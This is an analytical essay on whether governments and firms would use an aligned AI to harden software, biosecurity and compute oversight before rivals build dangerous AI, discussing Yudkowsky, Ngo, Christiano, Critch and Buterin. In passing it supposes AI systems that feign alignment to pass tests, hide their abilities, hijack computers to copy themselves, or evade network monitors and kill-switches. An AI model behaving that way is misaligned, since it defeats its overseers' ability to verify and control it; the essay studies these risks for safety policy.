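# Civilizational adequacy: would institutions use aligned AI to harden the world?

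## What does it mean to harden the world with aligned AI?

Civilizational adequacy is the degree to which a society takes the available measures that would serve an agreed goal. Writers on AI risk mostly use the phrase when arguing about a situation in which one company has built a very powerful AI system that does what the company intends. Other companies and states are months or years behind, and nobody can be confident that their systems will do what anyone intends. The first company's AI could help repair software, speed up vaccines and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. Writers disagree about whether governments, firms and public bodies would use it that way before the others catch up.

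Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, works through a version of this in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). His imaginary company, Magma, might release a dangerous system itself, or somebody less careful might. Magma could use its AI to research how to build still stronger systems safely, among other things, and to help governments and international bodies detect and defend against other people's unaligned AI. People arguing over adequacy assume that Magma's own system is safe and disagree about what everyone else would do next.

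An aligned AI is a system that reliably pursues what its operators intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. A system that faithfully serves a criminal gang meets this definition. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a set of policy recommendations, treats this as a separate danger, the "bad principal problem". Latecomers could therefore do harm with obedient systems as well as disobedient ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist in this debate, sets a much lower bar for alignment. He says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would accept a system that performs one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard is about whether anyone survives, and a hospital deciding whether to let an AI rewrite the software on its network would want a much higher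 one.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The head start is the time between defenders gaining a capability and hostile or careless actors gaining a comparable one. Yudkowsky says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He does not derive the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the same essay the gap ranges from six months to three years. He also counts from when the leader's system becomes dangerous, which may be well before the leader has made it safe. If the leader spends eighteen months of the two years on alignment, defenders have six months left. They have even less if the frontier developer that built the system neither shares it nor uses it on their behalf.

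### What hardening looks like

Hardening means making the world harder to damage. For example, firms sell made-to-order DNA and proteins by post. In Yudkowsky's catastrophe scenario, an AI emails a sequence to one of these firms, then bribes or persuades someone to mix what arrives. A firm hardens this route if it checks each order for dangerous sequences before filling it. Checking against known pathogens would catch a person ordering a known virus, but it would probably miss the wholly new proteins Yudkowsky has in mind. An aligned AI might help catch those by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does.

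In software, hardening mostly means finding and fixing flaws, which requires several people to act. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in open-source code that thousands of organisations use. Whoever runs the AI reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team, often unpaid, who looks after the code. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, both sides keep the details private until an agreed date, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The maintainer confirms the flaw and releases a patch, a change to the software that removes it, but the patch protects only the users who install it.

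AI could make the early steps much cheaper. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the next few years might go wrong, points out that developers now trade off fixing bugs against adding features. Donald Knuth escaped this trade-off with his typesetting program TeX by freezing its features in 1990 and only fixing bugs since, but most software isn't developed this way. If the cost of coding falls towards zero, other developers could escape the trade-off too. Cheaper coding would not by itself complete the last step, installing the patches. The same essay notes that many hospitals and city halls cannot afford full-time security staff to make sure every patch is installed.

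The third case is the oversight of AI computing. Training the most capable models takes large clusters of specialised chips, and *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends that governments block malicious actors from using them. An aligned AI could help inspectors find large undeclared training runs in data-centre records. Calling this oversight "hardening" stretches the word a little, since it restrains the people who might do damage but leaves their targets as fragile as before. It also needs a state's power to compel, unlike a DNA firm's screening of its own orders.

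Pessimists doubt that work of this kind would happen in time, and conclude that someone must carry out a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In this debate it has the narrower meaning of a deliberate action, usually by one actor with an aligned AI, that decisively changes the odds of survival by stopping others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's stock example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says that this slightly overestimates the power such an act would need, and that he does not advocate it. He has said that even destroying every chip factory on Earth would not count, because people would have rebuilt them a generation later.

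Others hope for gradual strengthening, in which many actors use AI defensively and protection builds up without a single decisive step. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) describes a position in between in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which separates the size of a change from the number of people who make it. He imagines a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. A pivotal process is a collective effort, but because it aims at a decisive result, it requires much more coordination than a thousand hospitals separately updating their computers.

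### Adequacy, efficiency and exploitability

Both sides make claims about how well institutions adopt the good options available to them. The usual vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse.

A share price is efficient, relative to you, if nothing you know lets you predict its average movement, even though it may jump tomorrow. A wrong price is exploitable only if someone can profit from the mistake, which isn't always possible. In the book's example, 20,000 people convinced that house prices always rise are bidding for 10,000 houses in a town called Boomville. Hedge-fund managers can see that prices will fall, but to profit they would have to borrow houses, sell them and buy them back later. This is easy to do with shares but impossible with houses, so the prices stay too high.

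A system is adequate if it turns its resources into something people want at a given rate, whether or not anyone can profit from it. In Yudkowsky's usage, part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no obvious opportunity to do so has been missed. A claim of inadequacy therefore needs a goal and a rate. Without them it is meaningless, because every society falls short of some cleverer one we can imagine.

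His main example is monetary policy. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, he argues that Japan's central bank cost the country trillions of dollars in growth by creating too little money. Investors had already allowed for the error in Japanese share prices, so an outsider who spotted it could not make money by betting against those shares. Only the bank could correct the error, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, so nobody passed up a personal gain by leaving it uncorrected.

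The facts of this case are disputed. Yudkowsky reports that under a new governor the bank set out to double the money supply, and that real growth of 2.3 per cent followed immediately. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the book gets the Japanese episode wrong in a way that undermines one of its key points. Even if his account is correct, one growth figure after one policy change would be weak evidence. The example still shows how such an error could last, and little in the AI debate depends on whether this particular error existed.

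The book's explanation of why some gaps close and others do not is more relevant to hardening. In a field where researchers chase citations and funders chase prestige, nobody takes on a project that would save many lives but bring neither. If only the researchers are motivated this way, a single altruistic researcher can fix the problem by applying to a willing funder. If both groups are, a lone altruist in either group can't find a partner in the other.

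An aligned AI would be like a very able volunteer on one side of the exchange. Where only skilled labour is missing, as with an overworked maintainer who would gladly fix a flaw, the AI supplies it and the gap closes. If the maintainer's patch then goes to a hospital with nobody to install it, there is a second fault, which a better supply of patches would not fix. The theory of inadequacy seems to me most useful here because it directs attention to the number of separate faults between a capability and a protected user.

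### Three ways to fail

An institution may fail to put a defence in place because it is unable to, does not choose to, or acts too late. These three kinds of failure have different remedies, and identifying each one requires different evidence.

One sign that people are unable to fix a problem, rather than indifferent to it, is that they try hard and get nowhere. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, Yudkowsky describes American infants who were dying of liver damage while the law barred the sale across state lines of Omegaven, a product that could have helped them. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston, which few would have done if parents did not really care. Similarly, a hospital technician might ask every year for money to install patches on the hospital's computers and be refused every time. Another sign is that people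 inside an institution privately agree with its critics. Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, observes that many experts inside an institution may know the right policy while something prevents them from acting on it. The best evidence comes when someone removes the obstacle. If the technician gets the money and the patches are then installed, lack of money was the problem.

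An institution is unwilling rather than unable when it has the staff, funds and legal power to act, knows about the danger, and spends its effort on something else. Strong evidence of unwillingness would be a record of a minister turning down a costed proposal, or a similar body that went ahead in the same position. In Yudkowsky's account, the Bank of Japan was unwilling, since the government pressed it to change course and it refused. But refusal does not prove inadequacy, because the people who turned a measure down may have been right that it wasn't worth doing.

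The line between the two also depends on which decision-maker one considers. A hospital that says it cannot afford a security team has a budget but spent it on nurses. Its managers may have had no real choice, but the legislature that set the budget had one.

Defenders' delay runs from when they could first have acted to when the protection is in place, which may be long after it is announced. Whether the delay is too long depends on their head start over attackers. Taking three months to install a patch is tolerable if attackers need two years to find the flaw, but too slow if they need three weeks. Slowness usually results from shortage or indifference, but it deserves its own heading because an institution can eventually do everything right and still fail by acting too late.

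Even Yudkowsky, who is not optimistic about institutions, warns against finding all three everywhere, because once one problem explains a failure there is less reason to infer the others. If a shortage of staff accounts for every missing patch in a hospital, there is no reason to add that its managers are indifferent. The cause affects how much an aligned AI could help. It could take over much of the work that a short-staffed hospital cannot pay for, but it could do far less about a ministry that had the means and preferred to use them elsewhere.

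### Evidence from systems that may not be aligned

All the evidence on these questions is greatly limited because today's AI systems, though useful, are not known to be aligned in the sense above and are weaker than the hypothetical system. Their record in defence is therefore only indirect evidence about the case in dispute.

The proxy could make institutions look worse than they would be. An agency that won't let an unproven model change the code on a hospital network may be acting sensibly, and it would have less reason to refuse if the model were reliable. A stronger system might also do the installing and monitoring that hospitals now lack the staff for. But the proxy could also make institutions look better than they would be. A developer loses little by sharing a tool that finds software flaws. It might be much less willing to share a system that gave it a decisive advantage over its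 rivals, and a government might be less willing to let it keep such a system.

Good behaviour by present systems is also limited evidence of how later ones will behave. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems will not appear at safe levels of capability. His example is a system that acts more aligned than it is, which a weak system might never attempt. His argument does not limit what one can learn about institutions' budgets, legal powers and working habits, which would be much the same for an aligned AI.

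Even if the leading developer's AI is aligned, a health ministry might not be able to tell whether to trust it. The ministry would have only the developer's word and whatever tests it could run, and an AI that was pretending to be aligned would try to pass the same tests. Some of the caution that now slows the defensive use of AI would therefore remain, and would still be reasonable, after an aligned system existed.

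## Why do pessimists expect institutions to fail?

The best-known pessimistic argument is mostly about technology, and institutions come into only one step of it. Yudkowsky published it in *AGI Ruin*, having defended much of it the year before in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo and Yudkowsky held the debate in 2021 over several chat sessions, with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares as moderator. *AGI Ruin* is a list of 43 loosely ordered points, but the ones that bear on defence boil down to three premises and a conclusion:

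1. Within months or a few years of the first developer, several others will be able to build AI that could destroy the world.
2. One such system, if it is unaligned, is enough to kill everyone.
3. Ordinary defence will not prevent this.
4. So if anyone is to survive, an early developer must use its AI to do something decisive that stops the others.

Yudkowsky argues that because chips and methods keep spreading, actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build dangerous AI. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay dangerous AI, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In his debate with Ngo, he described a best case in which only a few actors have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do most of what people can. For between three months and two years, those few could at least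 agree not to scale it up, but after that too many people would have the code.

He holds the second premise because he thinks a system far cleverer than people could acquire the means to kill them all with only an ordinary connection to the outside world, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If five latecomers each run an independent one-in-five risk of releasing such a system, and every release is fatal, the chance that people survive is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. But by then the first developer would have had an aligned system for some time, and might have used it to protect everyone else. The third premise is that this would not work.

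Yudkowsky's conclusion describes what somebody would have to do for anyone to survive, and he doubts that anybody will do it. Whether one developer would be entitled to act alone is a separate question.

### Too weak, or too little used?

Ordinary defence could fail in two ways. It could be insufficient, so that an unaligned AI kills everyone even though every DNA firm screens every order and every hospital installs each patch the day it comes out. Or the same measures could be sufficient, but firms and hospitals adopt only half of them before the attack. Only the second is a failure of adequacy, because better-run institutions would not save anyone if the defence itself were insufficient.

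When *AGI Ruin* discusses defence, it mostly argues that defensive measures would be insufficient. Yudkowsky claims that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning a use of AI that is weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world. One of his examples is an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public reasoning. He thinks this would be good, but that a careless rival would still destroy the world six months later. His argument does not assume that the public would be slow to listen.

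He took the same line when Ngo suggested that AI might become superb at mathematics well before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky said that if anyone could name a way to save the world by proving a theorem, he would switch to it, because a much safer system could do the job, but he couldn't think of one. In a later session, he said he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, before the world ends. But he saw a path to a pivotal act from designing nanomachinery, and none from proving theorems. These are claims about engineering, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how good a country's institutions are.

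Ngo proposed monitoring every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on one together without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that countries in history books do not behave like that, and that monitoring at the level they would accept would not work well enough once the know-how had spread. These two claims can be closely connected. If countries will accept monitoring only up to level 3 on a strictness scale of 0 to 10, and the spread of dangerous AI stops only at level 8, then the monitoring they adopt is insufficient because they won't adopt more.

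Such a gap can narrow from either end. A frightening accident might make countries accept level 5. An aligned AI that could spot hidden training runs in data-centre records, without showing inspectors anything else, might make level 5 as effective as level 8 was before. In his reply, Yudkowsky said that the AI added little to Ngo's proposal and asked why people could not carry it out now, if it was possible at all. He did not consider using AI for this kind of inspection.

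That question is a good way to tell whether a plan needs AI, but it tells us little about whether AI would help. People in an inadequate society leave undone many things they could do today, and some of these might get done if the work became ten times cheaper. A pessimist who believes institutions are inadequate should be especially slow to conclude that a measure wouldn't work just because nobody has taken it.

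Ngo also suggested that an AI might produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would scare the world's leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky objected that this would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst thing to try to align an AI to do. The objection is much weaker if the AI is already aligned and its operators want it to present honest evidence. Whether the leaders would then act on that evidence is a question of civilizational adequacy.

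In their second debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how governments would react to AGI, and Yudkowsky's leading guess was that they wouldn't. He thought it over 50 per cent likely that a given government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. He thought the most one could hope for was a response like that of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when they installed a direct line between their leaders and took care to avoid steps towards a full nuclear exchange.

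Yudkowsky made the plainest case for non-adoption near the end of that debate, when Ngo asked what powerful AI might do before it became lethal. He answered that new abilities would not change much, because technology is no longer what holds the economy back. He said that people can already design a vaccine in a day, but bureaucracy determines how long everyone waits for it, and that they know how to manufacture cheap houses, but the existing building industry lobbied successfully for rules against them. Ngo agreed that such barriers are a huge problem but doubted that they were severe enough to hold back AI's effects until a sudden catastrophe. Both men were talking about economic growth, and a government might be quicker to remove barriers to a defence against an attack it could see coming.

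Judging only by the texts, Yudkowsky's pessimism in *AGI Ruin* rests mostly on the argument that defences would be insufficient, while the political argument that institutions would not adopt them matters more in his debate with Ngo. He said in 2021 that the world would be vastly safer if only two centralised actors could ever build AGI, a better arrangement than he expects, but that the odds of survival would still be below even. Those odds include the risk that the two actors fail to align their own systems, so they don't estimate how well aligned AI would work in defence or show that politics is the smaller part of the problem.

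This difference affects what people should conclude from evidence about adoption. Someone who thinks the defences are too weak has no reason to become more hopeful if hospitals and ministries adopt them quickly, but someone who thinks the defences are strong has good reason to worry if adoption is slow.

### Where inadequacy comes from

*Inadequate Equilibria* offers a general explanation of non-adoption. Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary division.

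One group of failures comes from decisions made by people who do not bear the results. A procurement officer who buys insecure software for a city will probably have moved to another job by the time criminals break into it. She may choose that software even if she is hardworking and honest, because she gets credit for staying within her budget but not for preventing break-ins.

Pessimists also expect institutions to fail when somebody has the knowledge that a decision-maker needs but cannot pass it on credibly. Economists usually illustrate this with used cars. The seller knows whether the car is sound, but sellers of bad cars make the same promises, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth, and owners of good cars stop selling. A firm that uses AI to check software could face the same problem. If customers cannot tell its careful work from a rival's worthless certificate, they will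 pay the same for both, and the careful firm may give up.

Yudkowsky gives most importance to the third group, systems that nobody can improve by acting alone. Such a state is called a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose that a secure messaging system for hospitals is useless to the first hospital that installs it, because no other hospital can exchange messages with it. Once most hospitals have it, every other hospital gains by joining. Universal use and no use are both stable, so the hospitals may go without the system for decades although all of them would prefer that everyone used it.

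One of the book's longer cases involves all three causes and concerns babies whose parents drove to Boston for a drug called Omegaven. These babies had too little working intestine to absorb food, so hospitals fed them through a vein. The feed has to contain fat, and for years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only a soybean-oil product, which doctors came to blame for damaging the babies' livers. Omegaven, which is made from fish oil, was already on sale in Europe, and when doctors in Boston gave it to such babies, the babies' livers recovered. The FDA approved Omegaven in 2018, the year after the book came out.

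Yudkowsky tells the story as a dialogue in which a visitor from a better-organised world keeps asking why nobody has fixed the problem. Officials can expect blame for approving a harmful product but usually hear no complaint when they leave a helpful one unapproved. A parent in another state can't easily tell which hospitals get good results, since every hospital claims to. Voters could in principle demand a better regulator, but anyone who abandons the two main parties over this wastes their vote unless millions of others do the same in the same election.

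The regulators had a stronger case than the dialogue suggests. The early results came from small groups of babies without random assignment, and the Boston doctors also gave less fat overall, which may have helped by itself. A better fat already existed, so an aligned AI would have added little by inventing one, but it might have saved years by making a proper trial faster and cheaper.

### What would make an operator pay for hardening?

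An example with invented numbers shows what it would take to change such decisions. Suppose the operator of a water plant can harden its control system at a cost of 10. This would save the operator 4 in expected damage and other people 20. Society would gain 4 + 20 − 10 = 14, but the operator would lose 10 − 4 = 6, so it does nothing.

A promise among operators would not solve this. Suppose there are many plants like this one, and hardening each plant protects the others' customers and businesses, so that each operator gains 20 when the rest harden. If all harden, each ends up 14 better off. But an operator that breaks the promise while the others keep it saves 6 and ends up 20 better off. Unlike the hospitals with their messaging system, the operators would need someone to enforce the agreement permanently.

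Several things could change the operator's choice:

| Change | Cost to operator | What operator gets | Net result for operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Liability for half of others' losses | 10 | 4 + 10 | +4 |
| Subsidy of 7 | 10 | 4 + 7 | +1 |
| AI cuts the cost to 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| AI cuts the cost to 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| AI cuts the cost to 5, and liability for a tenth of others' losses | 5 | 4 + 2 | +1 |

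Liability makes the operator pay for harm to others that it could have prevented. Without cheaper AI labour, hardening is worthwhile to the operator only if it expects to pay more than 30 per cent of that harm, since 30 per cent of 20 is the missing 6. Courts might well make it pay less, because victims often cannot show which plant's weakness let the attacker in. An operator that would go bankrupt after a disaster also has less reason to fear liability.

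A subsidy must exceed 6. It only transfers money from taxpayers to the operator, so society still gains 14, minus the cost of running the scheme. But a legislature has to pass it, and legislators do not bear most of the losses from a failed water plant either.

Cheaper AI labour could lead the operator to act without a new law, but only if it brings the total cost below 4. If 8 of the original 10 is skilled labour and AI makes this labour almost free, the cost falls to about 2 and the operator goes ahead. If only 5 of the 10 is labour and the rest is testing and lost production while the plant is shut down, even free labour leaves the cost 1 too high. Making the operator liable for slightly more than 5 per cent of the harm to others would then be enough. So even where AI doesn't solve the problem alone, it could help a great deal by making weak laws sufficient where only strong ones would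 have worked before.

The operator also has to believe the figures. If it cannot verify a vendor's claim about the damage that hardening prevents, it may count the saving of 4 as only 1, and then a cost of 3 is still too high. AI would also change the danger. Suppose that attackers use it to double the expected damage, so that hardening saves the operator 8 and others 40. At the old cost of 10, the operator would lose 2 by hardening, while society would gain 38. At a cost of 5, the operator would gain 3 and would harden without being legally required to. These figures assume that hardening works. If ordinary defences are too weak, as Yudkowsky claims, making them cheaper would not solve the problem.

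### Are the failures hand-picked?

In the second debate, Ngo complained that a writer who collects only failures can make any civilisation look hopeless. Yudkowsky had cited the FDA's decision early in the covid-19 pandemic to stop hospitals from using their own tests. Ngo replied that the pandemic could equally show that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He was objecting that Yudkowsky kept choosing the gloomy interpretation, and did not predict that governments would treat AI this way.

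Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's reading did not fit the details. He said the hospitals' tests were well established, while the government's own tests were giving bad results. He also argued that governments so afraid of new technology would have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and they had not. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not even realised they were an option, so his own rule had also failed to predict something important that governments did.

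The book responds to the complaint in *Living in an Inadequate World*, which warns that some readers will always find at least one cause of inadequacy in any system and conclude that they can outdo it. It recommends building an explicit theory of each field, including the conditions under which a system is efficient, and then adjusting one's judgement. This is sensible, but it does not provide a count of successes and failures. The book did not need one for its main purpose, which Aaronson explains is to work out when a person may reasonably act as if they know better than the leading experts. A few clear failures are enough to show that this is sometimes reasonable. But predicting whether institutions would harden the world requires knowing how often they fail and in what circumstances.

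Even the few failures are less clear than they look. Yudkowsky uses the Bank of Japan to argue that an outsider can confidently spot a mistake by experts. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* questions that lesson, because real growth averaged only about 1 per cent a year from the bank's change of course in 2013 up to 2017. A defender of the book can say that the bank never went as far as Yudkowsky wanted. If so, nobody has tested his advice, and the example supports neither side.

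Pessimists acknowledge some successes. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argues against expecting a small disaster to lead governments to handle AI well. Reformers have few comparable chances to show they can make a government perform far better than it ever has, so they should judge by governments' past record. But the same discussion treats the responses to the Soviet collapse and to the Y2K bug, the fault that made older software misread dates after 1999, as saner than the response to covid-19.

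Repairing the Y2K bug was a literal case of hardening, and the cost example would have predicted its success. A company whose billing system was going to fail on 1 January 2000 would have borne much of the damage itself, so the repair was often worth its cost to the company alone. The deadline was public, and most firms did not have to wait for others to act. People dispute how much the repairs achieved, since some countries that did far less also had few problems. But the case suggests a fairer way to use the theory, which is to work out beforehand who would pay for a defence and who would benefit, and then see whether institutions adopted it.

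Yudkowsky and Soares have since asked a great deal of institutions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and they take some hope from the world having so far avoided nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from their institute, likewise recommends that the United States build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and prepare for international agreements. These proposals are compatible with the earlier forecast, because one can urge governments to act without expecting them to do so. But they make the argument depend more on whether institutions are adequate, because advocates of an enforced halt think it would work if governments adopted it.

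## Why do others expect gradual strengthening to work?

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano's long reply to *AGI Ruin*, lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. Christiano, an alignment researcher, shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe. Even with a consensus, he thinks there is a good chance the world would respond totally unproductively, because people can fail at very basic tasks, especially new ones. He calls refraining from building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, since states have often failed to reach similar agreements even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and covid-19 made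 him less confident.

Christiano's limited optimism comes from a different picture of the years before the danger. Yudkowsky imagines a system far more capable than any other appearing in a world much like today's. Christiano thinks that by the time any AI can overpower people with nanomachinery, slightly weaker systems will already have killed everyone in a more boring way or radically advanced human research. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things and training weeds out those that don't. On this view, by the time a dangerous system appeared, laboratories, companies and armies would have been using AI nearly as capable for some time.

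### How partial protections add up

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He says that aligned AI could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by consuming the "free energy" (opportunities that nobody has yet taken) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. He gives no examples of free energy, but badly secured computers are an obvious one, since a rogue system could hijack them to run more copies of itself. If an aligned AI had already helped the owners secure them, the rogue system would have fewer computers to hijack.

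The table below shows how such measures combine, using the five latecomers from the pessimists' argument, who each have an independent one-in-five risk of releasing a fatal system. The effects are invented, and each row adds one measure to those above it.

| What aligned AI achieves | Chance that people survive |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| Shared alignment research halves each latecomer's risk | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
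| Demonstrations persuade two of the five to stop | 0.9³ = 73% |
| Better defences stop half of the systems released | 0.95³ = 86% |

None of these measures alone would raise the odds above 59 per cent, so none is pivotal. Yudkowsky would reject the last row, because he thinks ordinary defences would stop nothing at that level. Removing it still leaves odds of 73 per cent, since the first two measures work by preventing a release. But those two need latecomers to adopt the safer methods and leaders to believe the demonstrations, so their success depends on civilizational adequacy.

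The calculation also includes only five latecomers, and there is no reason to expect only five. If twenty more follow the remaining three, and each of the 23 carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of survival falls to 0.95²³, or 31 per cent. Gradual strengthening has to keep reducing the risk, or last until an agreement stops new developers from appearing.

Aligned AI might also help with the agreement by making inspections less intrusive, though Christiano does not discuss this. He compares Yudkowsky's way of restricting powerful computers, which relies on overwhelming force, with ordinary political influence. He admits that such a restriction would be an unusual success historically, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. This is a fair reply to someone who gives humanity a few percent chance of survival and dismisses a policy for having only a ten percent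 chance, though it doesn't show that the policy is likely to pass.

### What if AI improves suddenly, or people don't use it?

Christiano's argument requires AI to improve gradually enough for people to use weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Some of his critics doubt that it will. He has modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but approaches infinity at a finite date. These critics suggest there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in mundane ways and another, starting lower, for AI built specifically to improve itself.

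Suppose capability on the first curve is 1/(10 − t), where t is the time in years, and capability on the second is 0.1/(4 − t). At t = 3 the first curve is still ahead, by 0.14 to 0.10, and anyone extrapolating it would expect the explosion in seven years. Four months later the curves cross. Capability then starts growing ten times as fast, though without a sudden jump, and reaches infinity at t = 4. Institutions that had planned for seven more years would have had only one. Nobody knows whether a second curve exists, but smooth progress so far would not rule one out.

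The critics also question whether AI would speed up alignment research as much as it would speed up AI research. Success is fairly easy to specify when the task is to train a model faster, but much harder when the task is to make sure the model will never act against its operators. This worry is smaller for a developer whose AI is already aligned, but it remains because the developer's methods may not work on a latecomer's different design.

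The case for gradual strengthening also depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. In the comments under his post, Christiano put about 15 per cent on an AI "singularity" by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. A commenter who thought 2030 much more likely replied that anyone with that view should also expect less competence from governments, fewer useful warnings and less progress on alignment before the crisis. A short timeline therefore weakens the case both by leaving institutions less time and by making their response worse.

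Another commenter took up adequacy directly and explained why people might leave free energy unused even with an aligned AI at hand:

- They may not trust the AI enough. Few governments would let a supposedly aligned system take charge of securing their nuclear weapons, whereas a rogue system would not wait for permission to break in.
- The defence may break laws or need too many parties to agree. The commenter's example is a swarm of defensive nanomachines that harms wildlife and crosses borders.
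- Attack may simply be easier than defence. Nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, so defenders would have to prevent something that they have no reason to practise.

These reasons are strongest against exotic defences. A hospital can repair its computers and a laboratory can publish alignment research without consent from anyone abroad. But if protection requires the nanomachines, the optimistic case depends on institutions approving within months what they would now refuse outright.

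### Sharing out a pivotal act

Critch accepts that only a powerful intervention would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, but he wants many institutions to carry it out together. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", a secure internet with devices that shut down rogue AI. If states and companies built it together, the world would change piece by piece, and no laboratory would need to prepare to act alone and frighten its rivals by doing so. Critch asks readers to assume that the finished system would work, though he says it would need many more details. He also does not predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems.

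Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such measures are scary.

The engineering is less hopeless than these questions suggest, but detection is a weak point. A commenter who had worked on high-reliability systems sketched a design in which the machines that inspect network traffic can send only short, fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor, and a person reviews each alert before anyone acts. A rogue AI that took over one inspecting machine would gain little. But the commenter did not think anyone could yet say what a rogue AI's traffic looks like, and a detector sensitive enough to catch it will also disable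 harmless machines. At one false alarm per million machines each year, a detector watching two billion machines would wrongly flag 2,000 a year, some in countries that regard a foreign electromagnetic pulse as an attack.

If many states build the devices, they must also agree on who decides to fire them. If each state controls its own, a rogue AI can shelter in any country whose government hesitates. If the states hand control to a common body, that body would have much of the power that makes people fear a pivotal act. This part of Critch's example therefore needs almost everyone's consent. The secure internet is easier and can grow gradually, because each country that repairs its software gains something even if its neighbour does nothing.

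Another participant in the same discussion expected shared projects to suffer from design by committee, when careful developers would already be slower than reckless ones. Each extra party might shorten the head start by months. Critch would presumably reply that a lone developer also loses time if other governments notice its plan and try to stop it.

### Favouring defence and adapting to what gets through

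In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a programme that relies less on international agreement. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not give more power to a central authority. The name d/acc stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin distrusts central authorities partly because the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that covid-19 spreads through the air.

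He illustrates the programme with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing. Only about 60 per cent of people follow the advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when infected, yet the disease dies out in two months. To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented figures, that each case would infect 2.5 other people without any defences. Filtering cuts this by 40 per cent, to 1.5, and the people who follow the advice infect 60 per cent fewer others. Since they are 60 per cent of the population, the average falls by a further 36 per cent, to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters the average would be 1.6 and the outbreak would grow. A defence that works in the background can therefore make up for many people ignoring the advice, provided it is installed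 beforehand.

Some people expect superintelligent AI within about six years, too soon for air filters and secure software to spread, and Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his programme. He responded with two kinds of regulation. Legislatures could make users, deployers and developers liable for harm, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. Liability for owners would give the operator of a neglected water plant a reason to harden it. He prefers liability to detailed rules because rules go out of date. For example, a Californian bill defined dangerous models as those costing more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for a reported $6 million.

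If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI chips with a component that stops them from running unless three international bodies sign an approval every week. The approvals would cover every device or none, so a government could not easily exempt its army. This plan is much closer to Critch's pivotal process than to the air filters. Any one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI by withholding its signature. That would help safety, but it would also give governments a strong reason to refuse the chips.

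Buterin concedes that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe and usually escape regulation, and that the world is becoming less cooperative. He calls both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. His programme also depends on nobody getting too far ahead. In the worst case raised in his interview with 80,000 Hours, whoever first made a sudden leap could then find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over everything.

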